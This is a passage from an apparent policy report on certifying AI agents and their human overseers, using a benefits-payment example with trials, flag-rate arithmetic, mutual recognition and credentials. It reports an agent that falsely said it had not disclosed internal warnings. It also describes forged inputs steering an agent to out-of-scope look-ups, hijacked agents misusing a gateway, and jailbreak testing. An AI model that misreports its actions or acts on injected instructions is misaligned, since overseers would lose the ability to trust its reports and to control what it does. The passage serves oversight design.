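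The certifier also adds two seeded errors a day, which it should put in the claimants' documents before developer A's agent reads them. An error placed directly in the overseer's queue would only repeat the overseer's exam. If the certifier puts a stranger's payslip in the original file, it can find out whether either agent notices it, and whether an overseer who has been asked about a missing signature also checks the payslip. Some of these errors should come soon after an obvious failure and others hours later, in case the overseer's alertness fades as the programmers' did.

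The certifier forces a handover one day without warning the overseer. It cuts off the tax records at two o'clock, so developer B's agent can't check anything and passes every claim to the overseer. Claims arrive at 250 an hour, but the overseer needs two minutes to review each one and can review only 30 an hour. After an hour 220 are waiting, which is more than seven hours' work. Keeping up would leave the overseer 14 seconds for each claim, so the right response is to hold the payments, call for help and deal first with claimants who are about to miss their rent.

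On another day, the certifier tests how quickly payments can be stopped. It gives developer A's agent last year's benefit rates and measures the time from the first wrong payment to the last payment that leaves the system. Suppose the overseer takes 30 minutes to notice and five to confirm the fault and press stop, and developer B's system takes another five to stop sending payments. At 3.75 unreviewed payments a minute, 150 go out in those 40 minutes. The certifier should record the three delays separately because they need different remedies. The agency could add an alarm for unusual amounts to help the overseer notice sooner, but only developer B can make its system stop faster.

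The limits in this table are invented, and no existing scheme appears to require such a trial:

| Part of the trial | What the certifier records | What fails the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | How many the agents make and flag, and how many the overseer catches | More than five wrong payments a day on average |
| Sound claims | How many the overseer rejects or delays | More than 20 a day on average |
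| Full shift | Detection rate and time per claim, hour by hour | A detection rate below 80 per cent in the last two hours |
| Seeded errors | Where each one gets through | Any kind that gets through more than half the time |
| Forced handover | The backlog, and every payment made during it | Any payment that nobody checked |
| Timed stop | Minutes to notice, press stop and halt payments | More than 15 minutes in total, or a double payment after the restart |
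| Agents alone | The harm they cause without an overseer | No less harm with the overseer than without |

Everyone who will oversee the agents, including the people who cover holidays, should take some of the test shifts. If only the best overseer takes part, the result will overstate how well the others perform.

### Why better flags may help more than a better overseer

Reading all 2,000 claims at two minutes each would take 67 hours a day, or more than eight full shifts. The 200 flagged claims take 6 hours 40 minutes, which leaves the overseer 1 hour 20 minutes of the shift for breaks, phone calls and requests for evidence.

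Suppose the trial shows that the flags contain 14 of the day's 20 wrong decisions, fewer than the 16 that the agent's own test suggested. Six wrong payments then go out without the overseer ever seeing them. An overseer who catches 90 per cent of the other 14 misses 1.4 on average, so about seven wrong payments get through each day. With an overseer who catches 70 per cent, about ten get through. In general:

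wrong payments = *E*(1 − *fd*)

Here *E* is the number of wrong decisions, *f* the share of them that the agents flag, and *d* the share of flagged errors that the overseer catches. For 20 wrong decisions a day:

| Wrong decisions among the flags | Overseer catches 70% | Overseer catches 90% | Overseer catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| 17 of 20 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 19 of 20 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

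The flags contain 14 errors, so even a perfect overseer would leave six wrong payments a day, and the pair would fail the limit of five. If the flags contained 17 errors, the pair would pass with the overseer who catches 90 per cent of those errors. The agency could spend a lot of money on training the overseer before it noticed that the main problem was the errors that were never flagged.

Because the formula multiplies *f* by *d*, a small improvement helps most when it raises the lower of the two. If the agents flag 70 per cent of errors and the overseer catches 90 per cent of those flagged, raising the agents' rate by five percentage points prevents a further 0.9 wrong payments a day, while raising the overseer's by five prevents 0.7. The agents' rate can also rise by up to 30 points, compared with ten for the overseer's. Improving the overseer's rate would help more if the agents flagged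 19 of the 20 errors and the overseer caught only 70 per cent of those flagged.

Which claims the agents flag matters as well as how many. If they flagged another 100 claims a day at random, the flags would include about one more wrong decision every three days, and the overseer would have 3 hours 20 minutes more work every day. A rule aimed at a known weakness would do much better. For example, developer B could flag every claim with a payslip more than a month old. If this added 40 claims a day, including three of the six wrong decisions that the agents now miss, the flags would include 17 wrong decisions a day. But checking those 40 claims would take up all of the overseer's remaining 1 hour 20 minutes, so the agents would also have to drop some needless flags.

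### How many machines one person may watch

Regulators of driverless cars and drones also have to decide how many machines one person can supervise. California's bill SB 1246 originally limited how many driverless vehicles one remote operator could monitor, as CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reported in April 2026. The proposed ratio began at one person for every three vehicles and later became one for every five. The bill became law on 30 September, but CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists no ratio in its summary of the final version. From July 2028, companies must instead have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions.

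A network with enough capacity may still lack people to answer the calls. The June version of the bill also required enough staff for remote workers to respond immediately to every call and incident, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The analysis quotes Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, as saying that remote operators are responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time.

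Averages can mislead, as a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 illustrates. It reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles and left emergency workers who tried to contact the companies waiting up to 53 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The senator was promoting his bill, but the difficulty is real. If each vehicle needed five minutes of attention, an operator with five vehicles would reach the last one after 20 minutes, and an operator with 30 would take nearly two and a half hours. Even a strict limit on machines per operator works well only when the machines need help at different times.

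A required response time deals with this more directly. Separate rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) require companies to respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, CBS News reports. The rules also set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

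Any limit should also depend on what the person does. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, distinguishes a remote assistant, who advises a vehicle, from a remote driver, who brakes and steers it in real time. One person can plausibly assist several vehicles in turn but can't safely drive two at once. The benefits overseer is more like an assistant when approving flagged payments, and more like a driver when deciding claims by hand after the tax records go offline.

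The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that companies would employ flight coordinators to monitor individual flights and operations supervisors to oversee overall safety. A coordinator could monitor several drones at once, according to the drone school Pilot Institute. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 and was due that month.

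The benefits agency's joint certificate needs two limits, one on flagged claims per shift and one on how many deployments a single person may have to stop at once. Limiting flagged claims controls the overseer's workload better than counting agents does, because four small deployments with 50 flags a day each would take the same 6 hours 40 minutes as the present one. The second limit is needed because all four could use the same model and go wrong together. If the overseer needed ten minutes to stop each, the last would keep paying claims for 40 minutes.

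If the overseer can reliably review only 150 claims a day in the trial, the agency could keep the agents running but send them fewer claims until the flags improve, much as the California DMV can now restrict the size of a company's fleet.

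## Getting a certificate accepted by other organisations and governments

Suppose the two benefits agents and their overseer pass the joint trial, and the certifier grants them a certificate. The tax authority took no part in the certification, but it has to decide whether to open its records to developer B's agent. It can repeat the whole assessment, accept the certificate as it stands, or accept it and test only what differs in its own case.

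### What each choice costs

Repeating the full assessment is the most thorough option but also the slowest, and developer B has to hand over its agent, instructions and logs a second time. Accepting the certificate causes no problems until the agent does something harmful that the certifier missed. If ten public bodies accept the same certificate, a mistake by the certifier affects all ten.

Suppose a missed fault would cost the tax authority 500,000 dollars. A full repeat costs 60,000 dollars and finds 90 per cent of such faults, while a local test costs 10,000 and finds 80 per cent. With these invented figures, the average total cost depends on how likely the certifier was to miss something:

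| Choice | Cost of testing | Total if the chance of a missed fault is 1 in 100 | Total if it is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the certificate | 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Accept it and test what differs | 10,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| Repeat everything | 60,000 | 60,500 | 65,000 |

The local test is worth paying for if the chance of a missed fault exceeds 2.5 per cent. If that chance is 10 per cent, a full repeat is the cheapest choice only if a fault would cost more than 5 million dollars.

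For an agent that works with other agents, 2.5 per cent is probably too optimistic. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the tested setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary for more reasons when testers evaluate a system instead of a model, and for more still when they evaluate several agents. The tax authority could reasonably accept a certificate for a letter-drafting program without running its own tests, but not a certificate for these two agents.

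### A checklist for the relying party

The tax authority can find out what to test by comparing the certificate with its own situation. The answers in the last column are invented:

| Item | Question | Answer for developer B's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Did the certifier test the same version, data and tasks? | Same version, but with invented tax records |
| Tier | Which harms does the grade reflect? | Wrong payments, but not leaks of tax records |
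| Test date | What has changed since? | Benefit rates rose a month after the tests |
| Certifier | Who accredited it, and for which tests? | Accredited to test payment accuracy, but not data leaks |
| Unresolved findings | What failed, and what did nobody check? | The agent twice looked up a claimant's partner, and developer B has promised a fix |

Most mismatches require only an extra local test. New benefit rates, for instance, require a test on a few dozen claims that use those rates. Doubts about the certifier are more serious because every result on the certificate depends on the certifier's work. If the tax authority doesn't trust the certifier at all, it has to repeat every test.

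The checklist can be completed only if the certifier has published enough information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. A one-page certificate with only a logo and an expiry date would not meet that standard.

### Recognition among accreditation bodies

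Under a mutual recognition agreement, bodies accept one another's certificates without repeating the whole assessment. The largest such agreements are between accreditation bodies, which send experts to check one another's work. A body in one country then accepts that certifiers accredited in another are as competent as those it accredits itself.

Global Accreditation Cooperation is combining its predecessors' two arrangements into one with the same scope, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*. That scope includes bodies that certify people, which the older arrangement for certifiers already covered, according to IAAC's *International and Regional Accreditation Cooperations*. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

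The slogan is too strong for AI agents. The arrangement's members are accreditation bodies, so it does not by itself oblige a tax authority or a regulator to accept a certificate. It also doesn't make schemes equally strict, so one valid certificate might allow five wrong payments a day and another 20. Recognition works better for products such as electrical plugs, which certifiers in many countries test against the same standard. AI agents don't yet have such a standard.

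### How US agencies reuse security authorisations

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is a closer precedent because it concerns software that many agencies share. An official has to authorise a cloud service before an agency uses it. Under FedRAMP, a later agency can start from the file that an earlier one used, which includes a security assessment report and a summary of the service's controls, instead of assessing the service from the beginning. ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020) explains that the later agency reviews this file, decides whether the service meets its needs and issues its own authorisation.

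Draft rules that FedRAMP (2026) released for public preview in May make reuse the default by requiring an agency to base its decision on the existing file. The agency must not add security requirements unless its head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need, and it must notify FedRAMP if it asks the provider for extra information. The agency itself must still authorise the service, review the recommended settings and read the provider's continuing reports. It should also look at the files of other services the certified one depends on. The same check would be good practice for an agent built on another company's model.

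The ban on extra requirements puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants more testing. This is reasonable for cloud storage, because encryption works the same way whichever agency stores the files. An AI agent's error rate depends much more on whose claims it handles. Under similar rules for AI agents, relying parties should presume that the certifier's results are adequate for features that don't vary between customers, such as a software limit on payments, but be free to test the rest.

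Reuse has grown but is not universal. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), by the US government's auditors, found that 24 large agencies increased their authorisations by about 60 per cent between July 2019 and April 2023. Several agencies still used services that lacked the required FedRAMP authorisation. FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds* attributes this partly to a lack of oversight. The annual report of FSCAC, an advisory committee, lists measures to increase reuse first among the tasks Congress gave the committee.

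Capacity was another limit. In 2020, according to ITIF, a joint board that assessed services for the whole government usually took on three providers a quarter. Any other provider needed an agency willing to sponsor its first authorisation. Suppose that costs the sponsor 200,000 dollars, and nine later agencies each spend 20,000 on their own review. Together the ten agencies spend 380,000 dollars, instead of the 2 million it would cost if each did a full authorisation, but every agency would prefer to let another go first. GAO recommended guidance to make agencies track and report sponsorship costs consistently. Reliable figures would also make it easier to ask later users for a contribution. In this example, if each of the nine contributed 18,000 dollars, all ten agencies would pay 38,000.

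### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have begun to test AI together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI lists its members as institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In February 2026 the members announced that they agreed on some principles, including reproducibility and transparency. They had not yet settled how to evaluate whole AI systems as well as models, or what information evaluators should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). A relying party needs answers to both questions before it can use another country's test of an agent.

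In July the network followed with guidance on automated tests of language models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guidance is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance is advisory, so it doesn't require members to accept each other's results.

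The network's third joint exercise was its first on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another on cyberattacks. In the first part, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. These figures are not a sound basis for approving or rejecting either agent, because the institutes ran each combination of agent and language only once and say they were mainly interested in testing methods.

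The disagreements over scoring are more relevant to recognition. Two AI models judged the agents' behaviour alongside human judges. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. People could disagree too, because some questions had no obvious answer, such as whether an agent may send a doctor somebody's personal data without removing the name. If two governments answered that question differently, one could pass an agent that the other would fail for the same behaviour.

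Even an agreed answer may not be enough. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested the same three agents on the same 12 scenarios. Both used the same scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own test software, so the simulated users, tools and limits on run length differed somewhat.

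On the six scenarios that Singapore designed, one of the three agents completed 58 per cent of runs both correctly and safely in Singapore's tests, but only 35 per cent in South Korea's. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, it would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. The difference came almost entirely from correctness, because the agent handled data safely in 100 per cent of runs in Singapore's tests and 98 per cent in South Korea's. Its rank among the three agents for correctly completed runs also fell from first in Singapore's tests to last in South Korea's.

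Each figure comes from 60 runs, ten for each scenario, so chance may explain part of the gap. But a relying party should be wary of an agent that only just passed elsewhere. The relying party could accept results well above its own pass mark and repeat the tests where the result was close.

The institutes also found that an agent can do its job correctly and still mishandle data. In a scenario about security flaws, the three agents met at least 97 per cent of the correctness criteria, but only one run in ten met every safety criterion. So the tax authority can't infer from accurate payments that developer B's agent keeps tax records confidential.

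### Competitors that tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its hallucination tests, and were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to bypass their safeguards.

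A competitor has a good reason to look for faults, which a certifier paid by the developer may lack. But each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which could have made both less critical. They exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of misunderstandings.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned against precise comparisons. Each knew its own models better, and Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model didn't work well with Anthropic's tools. For one test, OpenAI's staff developed attacks against particular models and then reused them on the others, which might have different weaknesses. A relying party that reuses a certifier's old list of attacks has the same problem. The companies also tested the models through developer interfaces, with some safeguards relaxed, so they weren't testing the finished products. By the time they published the results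 in August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic hadn't tested.

The exercise produced two public reports and some new ideas for tests. It was voluntary and led to no certificate, so nobody had to accept its findings. Developers A and B could usefully copy it by attacking each other's agents before the certifier arrives.

A February 2025 agreement between the US AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, came closer to recognition. Scale planned to let developers test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. It was the first outside evaluator the institute authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

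The announcement described how results could be shared but did not require anyone to accept them. Testing and sharing results were both voluntary for developers, so a developer could keep a bad result private. The planned subjects included mathematics, reasoning and coding, so the results would also have been of little use to a tax authority assessing an agent that handles confidential records.

### Qualifications and security clearance

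Getting a certificate accepted elsewhere is in some ways easier for people than for AI agents, and military alliances have decades of experience recognising people's qualifications. NATO members have agreed on minimum qualifications for the controllers who direct aircraft to targets on the ground, so a pilot can work with a controller from another country. The alliance has been slower with AI. In 2023 it announced that a review board had begun to write a certification standard for responsible AI, but no NATO rule appears to oblige members to accept one another's certificates for AI agents.

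The benefits agency and the tax authority first have to agree on whose qualification counts. The overseer's certificate covers benefit rules and the two agents, but the tax authority may also want someone who knows how long employers can take to report a change in pay. Under EU law on professional qualifications, a host country can ask someone whose training differs substantially from its requirements to take an aptitude test or complete a period of supervised practice instead of earning a whole new qualification. The tax authority could do something similar, and an hour of cases with late or missing tax records might be enough for the overseer.

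Security clearance is a separate matter, because an overseer who is good at finding errors could still sell someone's tax return. In NATO, each country vets its own citizens and its allies rely on the result, but a cleared officer still sees only the secrets the job requires. Similarly, the tax authority could accept the agency's background check and show the overseer only the records of claimants whose cases are under review.

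### Access to logs and the power to stop

The overseer works for the benefits agency, but some of the evidence is in other organisations' logs. To investigate a wrong payment, somebody has to match developer A's decision with the tax authority's answer and developer B's payment. This is much easier if every log uses the same claim number and the systems' clocks are synchronised. The parties should also agree in advance who can see which records, since each may have a reason to withhold its own after an expensive mistake.

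The logs have to show what an agent did, because its own account can be wrong. In tests by Baek and colleagues, an agent handling a refund told a customer about internal warnings on the customer's file, then reported that it had not revealed them. An overseer who read only the report would have missed the disclosure.

Stopping an agent is more urgent. If all four organisations had to approve a stop one after another, and each took ten minutes, 150 unreviewed payments would go out before the agent stopped. Any one organisation should therefore be able to stop the agents alone. This will cause more mistaken stops, each delaying about 250 claims an hour, but delays are easier to fix than wrong payments.

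Coalition air forces have a more limited arrangement. A country may have a representative at headquarters, known as a red card holder, who can refuse to let that country's aircraft take part in a strike but can't ground another country's. The tax authority already has a similar power, because it can close its own database. But closing it isn't enough to stop wrong payments if developer B's agent carries on without the records, so the agreement should require the agent to hold every payment it can't check.

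The agreement also has to protect people who stop an agent in good faith. If developer B could charge the tax authority for every mistaken stop, the authority's staff would hesitate to stop an agent when they should. To prevent a hasty restart, whoever stopped the agents should have to agree before the agents run again.

### Who pays when two certified agents fail together

Suppose a thief uses a forged letter to change a claimant's bank details, as in the earlier example, and gets 5,000 dollars, leaving the claimant with no money for rent. Developer A can point out that its agent can't pay anyone. Developer B can reply that its agent paid the account on file, as its certificate allows.

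NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement deals with a similar problem, damage that visiting troops cause to outsiders while on duty. The host country settles the claim and pays the victim, then the countries divide the cost. If one visiting country alone is responsible, it pays 75 per cent and the host pays 25 per cent. If several visiting countries are responsible and the host is not, they pay equal shares and the host pays half as much as each of them. If nobody can tell whose forces did the damage, the countries concerned also share the cost.

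If the benefits agency were the host, it would pay the claimant 5,000 dollars at once, then recover 2,000 from each developer and bear 1,000 itself. The claimant would not have to prove which agent failed, which would be almost impossible without the logs. Under fixed shares, though, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one. The parties could use fixed shares for small losses and investigate large ones, adjusting the shares if they find from the logs that one developer was mainly at fault. They should also agree that a valid certificate doesn't excuse anyone from paying, or developers would have less reason to fix problems that the certifier missed.

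### What the tax authority accepts and what it tests

The tax authority can leave most questions about benefits to the certifier and concentrate on its own records:

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of payments | Accept, after a short test at the new benefit rates |
| The overseer's exam and the joint trial | Accept, after an hour of cases with late or missing tax records |
| Look-ups of people without an open claim | Test |
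| Leaks of tax data to developer A or to claimants | Test |
| Behaviour when tax records are old or missing | Test together with the agency |
| Time needed to cut off the agent's access | Test |

The tax authority can run the first test without an agent, by sending its own database forbidden requests, such as one for the records of a claimant's partner, and checking that the software refuses them all. If it does, the unresolved finding about partners matters much less, because the agent can't get those records even if it requests them.

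Leaks are harder to block, since the agent needs some tax data to do its job. The tax authority could plant a distinctive invented figure in each of 300 test records, then search for those figures in letters to claimants and in messages to developer A's agent. If none appears where it shouldn't, the leak rate is probably below 1 in 100, since a rate that high would produce no leaks in 300 tests only about 5 per cent of the time. At 2,000 claims a day, a rate just below 1 in 100 could still mean nearly 20 leaks a day, so the tax authority should also send the agent less data. To check a wage, developer B's agent needs the claimant's recent pay, but not their address or the name of their bank.

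Finally, the tax authority cuts off the agent's access without warning and times how long it can still read records. At 250 claims an hour, a delay of 15 minutes would expose the records of about 60 more people. During the same test, the agency should confirm that developer B's agent holds the payments it can no longer check.

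## Issuing, checking, renewing and withdrawing credentials

The tax authority has run its own tests and agreed to open its records to developer B's agent. From then on, its database receives about 2,000 requests a day from a program that identifies itself as that agent. The database has to answer each one in well under a second, which is too little time to repeat any tests, so it has to rely on the agent's credentials.

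### Four facts a credential may prove

A credential can prove which agent is making a request, who is responsible for that agent, what the agent is currently allowed to do, or what its certificate covers.

| Fact | Who can vouch for it | Sensible lifetime | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent this is | The organisation that runs it | As long as that copy runs | Copy 12 of developer B's payment agent, with its exact version |
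| Who answers for it | The parties to the contract | As long as the contract | Developer B for the design, the agency for its use |
| What it may do now | The owner of the data or money | Minutes | Read one claimant's pay for three months |
| What its certificate covers | The certifier | Up to a year | Checking and paying monthly claims for one benefit |

SpruceID, an identity software company, proposed a similar division in a comment to NIST. An agent would have a lasting identity tied to its organisation, short-lived permissions for each task, and a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. Dividing credentials this way makes sense because the facts change at different speeds. If one credential carried all four facts, the agency would have to replace it for every new claim, and would soon be tempted to issue one with very broad permissions instead.

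A valid identity is not evidence that an agent is competent. Suppose developer B's agent still uses last year's benefit rate. Its identity is genuine, developer B answers for it and it has permission to pay, so it passes every check but pays the claimant the wrong amount. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, argues that an employee may realise that a permitted action falls outside their responsibilities, but nobody can assume that an agent will.

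Only the certificate offers evidence of competence, and it helps only if somebody checks it. The Box Commons, a trade association that is still forming, proposes in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that agents should need behavioural safety certification before they can act in sensitive settings. The tax database would then refuse an agent whose certificate had lapsed, even if its identity was genuine. Without such a check, an agent could keep paying claims after the certifier had withdrawn its certificate. The proposed check would still be only as reliable as the certificates themselves.

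The overseer needs credentials for the same four facts, and must never share a login with the agent. An agent that could use the overseer's login could approve its own flagged payments, and the log would show that a person had approved them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, says people commonly let agents use their credentials. It also warns that users who are asked for permission too often learn to click "allow" without thinking.

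### NIST's ten design tenets

On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post by Harold Booth and three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter.

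Separating permissions from decisions matters most for developer B's agent. A forged letter may lead the agent to try to look up people without an open claim, but it can't change a rule that the tax database enforces. Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

NIST also admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its digital identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of work, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, raised basic questions in its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), about how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether permissions could change when an agent gains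 a new tool. The centre plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example systems.

A certifier can't reasonably fail an agent for not meeting a tenet that no available product meets. The certifier should list the gap among the certificate's unresolved findings, so that the tax authority can decide whether to send less data.

### One request from issue to log entry

The benefits agency can build much of this with existing tools. Before copy 12 of developer B's agent starts work, the agency's identity service creates a linked pair of keys for it, one private and one public. The private key produces digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. The tax authority receives the public key. The private key stays in a gateway, a separate program that all the agent's requests pass through, so the agent never receives it.

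At 10:14 the agent starts on claim 4417 and needs the claimant's recent pay. The tax authority's permission service confirms that the claim is open and issues a token, a digital permit to read that person's pay for September to November. The token expires after two minutes and works only with copy 12's key. The gateway attaches the token to the request, then signs and sends the request.

The database then checks that the signature matches copy 12's public key, that the token is current and belongs to that key, that the token covers the requested record, and that the certificate is valid for this version of the agent. All four checks pass, so the database sends three monthly figures without an address or bank details.

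Two seconds later the agent requests pay data for the claimant's partner, whose name appears in a letter on the file. The identity, the certificate and the signature are still valid, but the token covers only the claimant, so the database rejects the request. The agent should then hold the payment and flag the claim.

| Log field | 10:14:07 | 10:14:09 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Developer B's payment agent, copy 12 | Developer B's payment agent, copy 12 |
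| Working for | The benefits agency, claim 4417 | The benefits agency, claim 4417 |
| Request | Claimant's pay, September to November | Partner's pay, September to November |
| Certificate | Valid for this version | Valid for this version |
| Token | Covers the request | Covers a different person |
| Result | Three figures sent | Refused |

Refused requests are the more useful log entries because 50 in a morning would suggest that somebody has changed the agent or is attacking it. A single refused request may be a simple mistake.

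The log should also show when the agent is working for a particular person. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax, a technology company, distinguishes agents working for a business from agents working for an individual. Both have their own identity, but when an agent works for an individual, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent may do only what both of them are allowed to do. The agent does routine pay checks on behalf of the benefits agency, but if the overseer asks it to look again at a flagged claim, the request should carry the overseer's identity too.

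Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. For the agency, that would mean one permission to prepare a payment and another to release it. The agency could then withdraw permission to release payments without stopping all the work.

A short-lived token limits the damage from theft. Suppose a thief copies a token that works for an eight-hour day and gives access to every open claim. At the agent's normal pace of 250 look-ups an hour, the thief could read 2,000 records. If the token expired after two minutes, the thief could read about eight, and a token for a single claim would expose only one. A token tied to the agent's key is useless to a thief without the key.

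Thakker warns that a gateway that attaches credentials to any request will also do so for a hijacked agent. Security engineers call such a gateway a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its legitimate powers. If several agents share one credential behind the gateway, they also look identical in the logs. The gateway therefore needs its own list of permitted destinations and a separate key for each copy of an agent.

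Standards exist for most of these steps. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, a widely used way of delegating access, and to DPoP, which ties a token to a key. It also describes newer work on Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the limits on an agent's authority through a chain of people and agents. Without this, developer A's agent could pass on a request that it has no right to make itself.

### How quickly a withdrawal takes effect

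After the certifier withdraws the certificate, the agent can keep using the database until the database next downloads the list of withdrawn certificates. If it downloads the list every hour, the agent could make up to 250 more look-ups, compared with about 20 if it did so every five minutes.

Checking the certifier's website before every request would be faster still, but it would make the database depend on that website. If the site were offline for an hour, the tax authority would have to choose between refusing 250 requests and accepting requests from an agent that might have lost its certificate. Refusing is the better default for payments, but the agency would need staff to handle urgent claims during the outage.

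The payment system should check the overseer's credentials in the same way. If the overseer's certificate expires on Friday, their approval the following Monday should not release any money, so the agency needs a qualified substitute before then.

### Identity systems planned by governments

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would include AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the requirement to a digital birth certificate. Cossa said that the government did not yet have a unified system across its agencies, and that his office planned to start pilots in working environments that autumn.

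An agent's identity record is like a birth certificate, which records who somebody is and who their parents are but does not license them to drive. However, a person keeps the same birth certificate for life, while developer B could replace its agent's model next week, so the agent's identity record needs a version number.

China has an agent-interconnection standard, which helps agents from different developers exchange messages. Estonia has a plan for national agent identities, which would help a relying party find out which agent it is dealing with. Neither would show that an agent can calculate a benefit correctly. Before accepting a foreign identity, the tax authority would need to know who issued it, which company a court could hold responsible, and whether the authority could check from abroad that the identity was still valid.

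### Changes that reopen a certificate

A certificate should have an expiry date, but some changes can't wait for it. Brinsa argues that if an agent gains access to a live database, somebody has to check the existing evidence again, and that if a supposedly contained agent turns out to reach the internet, its approval should reopen even though the model hasn't changed. The rules for developer B's agent could be as follows:

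| Change | Example | Before the agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer B moves to a new base model | Repeat the agent's tests and the joint trial |
| Instructions | The agent must now flag old payslips | Retest its flags, including needless ones |
| Tools | It can now edit bank details | Block the tool until the certifier has tested it |
| Permissions | It may now make back payments | Extend the scope statement and test the new task |
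| Network access | It can reach the open internet | Stop it, close the connection and check the logs |
| Partner agents | Developer A updates its agent | Retest the pair and count the flags |

Developer B should report planned changes before making them. The agency also needs to detect unreported changes, for example by having the gateway compare the running version with the one on the certificate. The gateway can miss a change if developer B reaches its model through another company's service, because that company might update the model without changing its name. The contract should therefore require notice of such updates.

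Brinsa would allow a targeted check after a narrow change but require an independent assessment after a major increase in autonomy, with the criteria published in advance. Without published criteria, he warns, certification that adapts to change could become private negotiation. The advice is good because developer B will nearly always consider its own change narrow. The certifier could publish examples of narrow changes and treat any other change as major.

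An overseer's certificate should also reopen under stated conditions:

| Change | Example | Before the overseer approves payments alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed practice | Three months away from the work | A day of claims under a colleague's supervision |
| New agent or major update | Developer A's agent makes different mistakes | A short test on the new version's errors |
| Failed seeded errors | The overseer catches fewer than 32 of 40 in a month | A retest and a review of the workload |

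A good overseer will sometimes fall below the limit of 32. Someone who finds 90 per cent of errors in the long run has a 1.6 per cent chance of finding fewer than 32 in a given month, and about a 17 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a year. For someone whose rate has fallen to 70 per cent, the monthly chance is 89 per cent. A score below 32 is therefore a good reason to retest an overseer, but weak grounds for dismissal. The examiner should also check whether the agents changed that month, because a large number of needless flags can make anyone miss more errors.

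The joint certificate should lapse whenever one of its parts does. Otherwise the agency could replace the overseer and keep a certificate based on how well the previous overseer worked with these agents.

### Fixed expiry and continuous monitoring

With a one-year certificate and no monitoring, a fault that began on a random day would last six months on average before a renewal test could find it. If it caused six extra wrong payments each working day, the total would be about 780.

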